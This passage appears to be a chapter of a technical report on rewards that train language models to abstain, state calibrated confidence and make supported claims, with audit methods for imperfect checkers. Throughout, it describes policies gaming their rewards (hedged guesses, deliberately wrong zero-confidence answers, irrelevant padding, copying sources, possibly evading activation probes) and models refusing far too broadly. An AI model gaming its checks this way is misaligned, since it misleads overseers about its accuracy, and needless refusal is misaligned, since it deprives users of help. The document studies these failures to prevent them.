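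Granite went from rarely abstaining to always abstaining over a small range of rewards, which its accuracy helps explain. A model that is right about 47% of the time, and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, should answer everything when the threshold is 37.5% and nothing when it is 50%. Granite could distinguish them to some extent, since at a reward of 0 it still answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of those right. But a tool that declines 78% of questions would be useless for many purposes.

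Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy, but their results for Qwen are less encouraging. With an abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. With a reward of 0, it gave about 10 fewer right answers, and its share of wrong answers hardly changed. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

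On open-ended math problems, Granite failed in the opposite way. It did not learn to abstain with a reward of −0.25, because it had abstained on only 0.03% of problems beforehand, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers contained an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were replaced by "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The version without this fine-tuning had got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the fine-tuned model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its accuracy was 31 points lower.

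Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain too broadly. In the TruthRL experiments, one baseline learned from examples that paired "I don't know" with the factual questions it couldn't answer. It then declined 91.3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with three rewards declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

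Whether a model abstains too often depends partly on how the tester scores abstention. TruthRL found that a training reward of 0 for abstaining worked better than −0.5 or 0.5, but its evaluation also scored abstentions as 0. When given documents, the Llama model trained with a reward of 0 got 56.6% of CRAG questions right and declined 24.0%, while the one trained with 0.5 got 50.5% right and declined 33.7%. If each abstention instead earns half a point and each wrong answer loses a point, the second model scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

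### Recognizing an abstention

A three-way reward needs a checker that can sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the experiments, this was easy because the policy was instructed to write "I don't know" in a fixed place or choose it from a list. Free text is harder to sort because a response can abstain without the usual phrase, as in "The records I have seen disagree," or express doubt while still giving an answer, as in "It was probably 2016, but I'm not certain."

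A badly designed scoring rule can remove the penalty for wrong guesses. Suppose a program gives 1 point if the response contains the right year, 0 if it contains "I don't know", and −1 otherwise. A policy can write "I don't know, but perhaps 2016" every time and score 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong.

Errors in checking answers also affect how often a model abstains. When TruthRL replaced its LLM judge with a rule-based checker, the model came to decline almost every question, probably because the checker rejected many right answers. The model answered 3.6% of questions wrong, and its score of −3.6 implies that it got almost none right. In one example, the stored answer was a sentence saying that Lizzo had never won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The LLM judge accepted "0", which a program comparing strings would reject.

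If a checker rejects a share *f* of right answers, a policy that is right with probability *p* earns a point with probability *p*(1 − *f*). With three rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if this probability is above 50%. When *f* is 40%, *p* has to be more than 83%, and when *f* is 50% or more, answering never has a higher expected reward. Under pass/fail scoring, the same false negatives would slow learning, but they wouldn't make abstaining score better than answering.

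### Rewarding stated confidence

A designer can have the policy give a confidence level with each answer instead of choosing one threshold before training. Each user can then ignore answers below their own threshold. This is useful only if the confidence levels are calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this using the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 80% gives a Brier score of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower is better. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

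- Right answer: 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- Wrong answer: −*q*²

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward simplifies to:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the average reward is highest when the policy states its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the policy should also give the answer most likely to be right. At *p* = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 if the policy states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

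Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to give the model reason to be uncertain. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
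|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Math, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point on the training tasks. The first row is what one would expect from a model that reports nearly 100% confidence in every answer, since 100% minus 63% is 37%. Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar datasets confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average. A user who set a threshold of 75% there would accept many answers that were less than 75% likely to be correct.

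Another version of the math model was first fine-tuned on 500 written examples of how to analyze uncertainty. This reduced its calibration error on other datasets to 0.18, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its knowledge.

A model can be well calibrated even if its answers are bad. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that training can produce such a model. When they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only for its Brier score, its accuracy fell to practically zero on all four datasets.

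Even when the reward includes correctness, a policy can sometimes score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose with 0% confidence, which earns 0. If the Brier score counts *k* times as much as before, an honest policy earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. With *k* at 2, this is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. Replacing the Brier score with another standard measure, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, creates the same problem for any *p* below about 65%.

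The results on a modified HotpotQA, divided by difficulty, largely match this arithmetic:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy (%) | Accuracy, medium (%) | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

With the double Brier score, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions, where the policy was least likely to be right. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but had little effect on another, even on the hard problems in that set. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the exploit appears. Some of the deliberately wrong responses were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user would understand as an abstention. A plausible false answer with 0% confidence is more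 dangerous because the user might overlook the number.

### What counts as a hallucination rate

When models can abstain, "hallucination rate" can mean several things. The AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) separates wrong answers from abstentions. It was introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

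The main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate separately:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

In other words, of the questions a model failed to get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer. Consider three invented models that each face 100 questions and give no partial answers:

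| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 | 1 |
| Wrong | 15 | 18 | 1 |
| Declined | 15 | 42 | 98 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 18% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | 55 | 22 | 0 |

Model A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model B, yet it has a higher hallucination rate by the benchmark's definition. The rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed, and A failed just 30. This definition is reasonable for measuring how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. The share of answers that are wrong is a better guide to how far to trust an answer, and by that measure A is best and C is worst.

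Model C is realistic. On an earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, meaning it gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The company's overall index can also favor a model that declines to answer, because it gives up to 10 points for accuracy on this benchmark and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points, while one that answered every question and got 40% right would earn 4.

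The ranking of the strongest models also depends on the measure. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and that Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. The best overall scores were only slightly above 0. In the latest results, which use a harder set of questions, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

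Claude Fable 5.1's published overall score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's overall score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

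## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

To reward accuracy in long answers, a designer has to use a hallucination detector as the checker. If a team uses the detector only to evaluate a finished model, the errors it misses distort the score. During training, however, GRPO pushes the policy toward whatever the detector accepts, which can include answers that say very little, are off topic, or copy sentences from the sources.

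### Precision, detail and relevance

The simplest reward is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. An answer with one safe fact scores 100%, while an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 80%, although most readers would learn more from the second. Rewarding each supported claim would fix this, but a model could then raise its score by adding true facts that have little to do with the question. A model that Chen and colleagues were training at Meta did this when it answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law. They point out that a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score highly for both accuracy and detail.

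Their reward has a term for each problem. If a response makes *T* claims and the detector finds support for *F* of them, then:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*

*B* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference response from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weights *λ* and *μ*. A response without the required tags around its reasoning and answer gets −1.

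Suppose one answer about Wildes makes a single claim, which is supported, and another makes 50 claims, of which 40 are supported. With natural logarithms, they score as follows before any relevance bonus:

| Reward | 1 of 1 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision, *F*/*T* | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| First term only, *F*/(*T* + 1) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| With detail, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
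| With detail, *λ* = 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.16 |

Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also halves the score of the one-fact answer. It lowers the scores of slightly longer answers much less. An answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.80 on the first term, which is higher than the long answer's 0.78.

The first term also creates a confidence threshold, much as a penalty for wrong answers does. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current *F*/(*T* + 1), which is 78% for the long answer. Setting *λ* to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 70%, so the policy can include claims that are less likely to be supported.

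The relevance bonus is small by comparison. With *μ* at 0.1 and no detail term, the long answer scores 0.88 if the judge prefers it to the reference, while an essay on immigration law with 48 of 50 claims supported scores 0.94 without the bonus. The bonus therefore matters most when the answers in a group have similar precision.

### What the combined reward achieved

Chen and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned it on the most accurate of its own answers to about 3,000 questions, and then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions. They tested several versions of the reward on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

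| Training reward | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

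In the paper's main result, shown in the fourth row, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. This version used *λ* = 0, so the detail term had no effect.

The number of supported claims rose in the second row, which is surprising because the precision reward was expected to produce short answers. Chen and colleagues say they saw much shorter answers when they optimized for factuality alone, so the problem may depend on details such as the extra 1 in the denominator. Irrelevance was a more consistent problem. Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures, so a team that looked only at those measures would have chosen this version. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant.

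They also tried DPO on pairs of more and less accurate answers. The resulting model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. So the main advantage of GRPO with the combined reward was that it kept the answers useful.

Checking the claims took 32 H100 GPUs, as many as training the model. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, though with different models inside it, so the policy may have learned habits that VeriScore scores highly. No people checked the answers, partly because of the cost, which an earlier study put at about $4 per response. Even by VeriScore's count, nearly a third of the trained model's claims were still unsupported.

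### One contradiction and the answer fails

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A response scores 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also scores 1, because it contradicts none of the pages.

The system saves up to ten web pages for each question before training. When the model being trained answers, a program selects the eight most relevant passages, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model compares them with the whole response in one pass. Because it doesn't check each claim separately, the system processes responses two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

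The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first column is the share of unsupported claims in long answers, and the second is the share of wrong answers to short questions when the model was allowed to abstain.

| Training reward | Unsupported claims, long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| LLM judge's quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
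| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The VeriScore reward in this comparison apparently had no relevance term, so its drop on AlpacaEval fits what the Meta team found when it rewarded precision alone. The all-or-nothing reward avoided most of that drop. In biographies, the policy mostly removed false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

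The reward does not penalize leaving out true claims, and including any claim that might be contradicted lowers the expected reward, however small the risk. If an answer has 30 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of passing, the whole answer passes only 21% of the time, while an empty answer always passes. The KL penalty limits this pressure to omit claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the policy collapsed into brief, uninformative answers with a coefficient of 0.001, and that raising it to 0.003 prevented this. But they used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter model, so a value that is safe for one model may be too weak for another.

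Finding no contradictions is also weaker evidence of accuracy than finding support. The checker can reject a response that gives 2010 as the publication year of Wildes's book if a saved page gives 2016. But if the response invents an award that no page mentions, it passes because no page contradicts it.

A second team had less success with both rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retrained several models with the VeriScore and all-or-nothing rewards. They measured F1, which combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, on five sets of questions:

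| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing, while Llama gained more than six points. The F1 score may not rise when precision improves if the policy also makes fewer supported claims, and the training questions were different too. Luo and colleagues also used these rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them carefully. Still, the benefit of either reward probably depends on the model and the setup.

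Their own method checks facts before training. VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The policy then learns by imitation to write both the labels and the more cautious answer. With further training from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6.

### Checking the reasoning too

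These rewards cover only the answer that the user sees. Atmakuru and Goyal found that GRPO can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Two methods try to prevent this by fact-checking the reasoning.

Li and Ng give each sentence of the reasoning a score of 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait, let me think." The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Their method then reverses the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences in responses with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in responses with a negative one. For example, if a response has an advantage of +1.2, its contradicted sentences get −1.2. Training therefore makes contradicted sentences less likely even when the final answer is right, and supported sentences more likely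 even when it is wrong.

The method is inexpensive to run because the questions come with relevant Wikipedia passages, so it needs no search, and Vectara's HHEM model does the checking. Li and Ng trained on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 math problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and the share of correct choices on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%. The original was a pretrained model without instruction tuning, so almost any post-training might have helped. But the method also did better on HaluEval than two other versions of GRPO, one that rewarded only the final answer and one that added the sentence scores to the reward without changing the advantages.

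All of Li and Ng's hallucination tests require short answers or a choice between two options, so they don't show that long answers became more accurate. A policy could get a higher reward by filling its reasoning with true but useless sentences. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 gave worse results on HaluEval.

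*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's reasoning into atomic claims and uses GPT-4o-mini to check each one against a knowledge base. The reward is the sum of the share of claims that are supported; 2 for a correct final answer, 1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer; and 1 or −1 for the format. If we ignore the score for supported claims, a model trained on this reward should answer only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

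On 300 SimpleQA questions, this training reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The drop came from refusals, which rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five of the 300 questions.

The fact-checking seems to have contributed little to this result. Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with parts of the reward removed:

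| Reward | Wrong, SimpleQA (%) | Wrong, Chinese SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Format and supported claims | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| Format and final answer or refusal | 60.7 | 41.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 58.3 |
| All three, with −1 for refusing | 78.7 | 84.3 |

Rewarding supported claims without rewarding refusals led to more wrong answers. Adding the reward for supported claims to the other rewards changed the SimpleQA result by three points, which could be chance with 300 questions, and made the Chinese result much worse. Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the point given for refusing, which does not require fact-checking the reasoning.

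### Rewards that don't search during training

A team can also do the resource-intensive checking once, before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) samples eight answers to each question from the original model, splits them into claims and checks the claims against Wikipedia. The important supported claims become a checklist for that question. Supported and refuted claims become training data for a small "truthfulness" model that scores new claims without looking anything up.

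During training, one part of the reward measures how much of the checklist a response covers and how often it contradicts the list. Another part is the average truthfulness score of all the response's claims. Smaller terms reward general quality and format and discourage excessive length. Scoring one response takes about 2 seconds and no searches, compared with 11 seconds and about 33 searches for VeriScore on the same hardware. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but a team can reuse the results in later runs.

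Results for Qwen2.5-14B show why the reward needs both parts. In this table, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 100%. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Factual reward | FActScore (%) | LongFact precision (%) | LongFact recall (%) | Preferred, LongFact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8 | 68.5 | 61.4 | – |
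| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |

Training with only the checklist made the policy's answers longer but no more accurate. Training with only the truthfulness model made them more accurate, but the judge liked them much less. Combining the two kept the answers detailed but lost more than a third of the gain in FActScore. The 94.6% preference rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the original was a pretrained model prompted with ten examples, not a finished assistant.

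The checklist contains only facts that the original model already produced, so training with it can't teach the policy new ones. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want the policy to state the facts it has already learned and no others. The truthfulness model also has no sources, so it can't verify rare facts, such as birthdays, that weren't in its training data.

The company Goodfire gets its reward from a model's activations instead. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims in long answers from Gemma 3 12B. They then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the claims and another estimates how likely each is to be a hallucination. When the estimate is high enough, the system prompts the policy to keep, retract or correct the claim, and two more probes grade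 retractions and corrections. The reward is these grades multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but this figure is for the trained model running alongside probes, which flag claims for it to revise and choose the best of 32 revisions. On its own, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. The original model, with the same probes but no reinforcement learning, hallucinated about 31% less. Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes, and a team that deploys only the trained model should expect a reduction of 10%.

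When activations are used as a reward, the policy may learn to change its activations instead of its answers. To avoid this, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's researchers, explains the hope that this makes it easier for the policy to learn to stop hallucinating than to learn to evade detection. The policy can still influence the probes through its choice of words. But Gemini found fewer hallucinations when it graded the final answers without using the probes, and the trained model made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come just from fooling the probes or from saying less, though Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels.

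A probe can be highly accurate and still be unsafe to train against. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, describes a probe that identified correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly. When Yeung and Ramaswamy made it part of the reward, the model's performance collapsed. Their main model had only half a billion parameters, so a larger one might behave differently.

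### Copying as a way to be faithful

When the user supplies documents or a search engine retrieves them, a designer can reward faithfulness to them without further search. The usual reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can raise this share by copying from the documents.

Copied sentences almost always pass, since the passages contain them word for word. Sentences that a model writes itself are riskier. In a set of model responses that people had labeled, 12.2% of the models' own sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If *s*<sub>a</sub> is the share of the model's own sentences that pass, *s*<sub>c</sub> is the share of copied sentences that pass, and *ρ* is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is:

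*R* = *s*<sub>a</sub> + *ρ*(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>)

With the rates from those labels, an answer that copies 40% of its sentences scores about 0.92 on average, and one that copies everything scores 0.98. The policy can therefore raise its score by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. They measured copying as the share of words that fall in runs of five or more words matching the passages exactly. They call a sentence vacuous if the checker would accept it from the question alone. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how many of the expected facts appeared in the answers.

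| Training | Reward | Words copied (%) | Answer length (words) | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected facts found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

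Plain GRPO raised the reward score from 87.1 to 98.9, close to the maximum, but the model achieved this by copying nearly three-quarters of its words and cutting its answers from 74 words to 14. Those answers contained far fewer of the expected facts.

Both defenses limited copying but led the model to refuse more questions. With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were vacuous. The copy penalty reduced the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, by enough that copying would no longer raise the reward. Copying fell sharply, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal contains no copied words and no claims that the passages could fail to support. These refusals resemble the nearly empty answers that Yoon and colleagues found under format rewards.

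DPO had the same problem to a lesser degree. It raised copying to 53.4%, and still raised it to 44.9% when the two answers in each training pair contained similar amounts of copying.

### Giving each sentence its own credit

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it does little to favor good sentences over copied or vacuous ones. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from the original models and worked out which sentences GRPO would reinforce. Among the sentences whose probability would change, it would increase for 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and the passages supported, 72.0% of copied sentences and 58.8% of vacuous ones.

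Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns no credit if at least half of its words are copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the checker gives it a 50% chance or less of being supported. Otherwise, if *p* is the checker's probability that the passages support it, its credit is:

1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5

A sentence with *p* at 0.6 earns a reward of 0.26, and one with *p* at 0.9 earns 0.85. The policy therefore gets more reward for sentences that the checker gives a high *p* than for ones that barely pass.

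ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but uses the mean and standard deviation of credit across all sentences in the group's eight answers. In one example, an answer had one copied sentence, one vacuous sentence and one that was supported and in the model's own words. Ordinary GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, while ASC gave the last one +1.0 and the other two −1.0. A sentence that earns no credit, such as a refusal, always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and this is negative whenever any other sentence earns credit.

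The table below gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over five sets of questions. "Own sentences" are sentences the model didn't copy. The sentence reward in the fourth row checks whether each sentence is supported, but not whether it is copied or vacuous.

| Training | Own sentences unsupported (%) | Supported own sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
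| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

Models trained with the copy penalty had by far the lowest error rate, but only because they rarely answered. ASC was the only method that lowered the error rate and increased the number of supported sentences in all 20 combinations of four models and five question sets. Its median changes were a 38% lower error rate and 46% more supported sentences. Models trained with the sentence reward copied more than the original model in every combination, so scoring sentences separately isn't enough without the test for copying.

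Pham and colleagues measured errors with a judge that took no part in training and with human annotators. For Llama 3.1 8B, the annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after ASC, compared with 33.2% before. This is stronger evidence than in most of the other studies, although it covers one model and 250 questions. The evidence that ASC improves answers overall is weaker. Two LLM judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the original model's. In 75 comparisons, people preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

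It's also unclear whether a longer run or a larger model would learn to exploit the new tests. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each baseline was trained only once. The test for copying compares exact words, so a policy could pass by copying a sentence and changing enough words. ASC-trained models produced fewer of these near-copies than the original in 17 of the 20 combinations, but further training could change this.

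ASC gives no reward for refusals, so it discourages them even when they are right. When the passages didn't contain the answer, the judge preferred the original model's refusal to the ASC model's attempt. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals but haven't tested it.

Because ASC rewards faithfulness to the retrieved passages, a sentence can earn full credit even if it repeats an error in them, such as the wrong year of death in the LittleSis entry on Leon Wildes.

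## Measuring a checker's errors before and during training

All the rewards for long answers came from checkers that make mistakes, and a reward curve doesn't show how many. A rising curve means only that the checker accepts more responses. To estimate how many of those are right, someone has to label a sample without relying on the checker.

### How to audit a checker

An audit has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a right response, such as "every date in the biography is true".
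2. Collect responses from the current policy, one for each of many prompts, and run the checker on them. Then draw one random sample from the accepted responses and another from the rejected ones.
3. Ask people to label both samples, using sources but without seeing the checker's verdicts.
4. Estimate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate, which is the share of right responses that it rejects.
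5. Repeat the audit on new responses as training changes the policy.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong can be much higher than the false positive rate. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are right, and the checker has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. Of 1,000 responses, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. The checker accepts 90 of the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones, so a third of the 135 accepted responses are wrong. With the same error rates, the result depends heavily on how good the policy is:

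| Right responses per 1,000 | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |

An auditor has to work in the other direction, from the two samples to the error rates. Let *a* be the share of all responses that the checker accepts, *w* the share of audited acceptances that are wrong, and *m* the share of audited rejections that are right. Then:

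- False positive rate = *aw* / (*aw* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*))
- False negative rate = (1 − *a*)*m* / ((1 − *a*)*m* + *a*(1 − *w*))

In the example, only 10 of the 865 rejected responses are right, so an audit of 300 rejections should find three or four. If it finds two, the estimated false negative rate is 6%, and if it finds six, the estimate is 16%. When right responses are rare, the sample of rejections needs to be large.

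A checker may still accept some wrong responses even if an audit finds none. If a share *e* of accepted responses is wrong, the chance that 300 random acceptances include no errors is (1 − *e*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance is 5% when *e* is about 1%, so an auditor who finds no errors in the 300 can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of accepted responses are wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take an audit of about 3,000 acceptances that also found no errors. If a checker accepted half of the 5.3 million responses that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on, and 1% of those were wrong, it would have accepted about 26,500 wrong responses.

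The bound also assumes that the audited responses are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. At that correlation, 300 responses in groups of eight provide about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 5%. Auditing only one response per prompt avoids this problem.

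Labeling errors limit the audit too. The two students who labeled claims for HalluHard agreed only 92.5% of the time on whether a cited work supported a claim. Labels of that quality can't establish that a checker is wrong only 1% of the time.

Suppose that after some training the checker accepts 60% of responses instead of 13.5%, and a new audit finds that 90% of the accepted ones are wrong. The reward has more than quadrupled, but the share of responses that are both accepted and right has fallen from 9% to 6%. A team that audited only before training would have seen the reward rise but missed this fall.

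### Combining the two error rates

A common way to summarize both error rates is Youden's index, which dates from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests:

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

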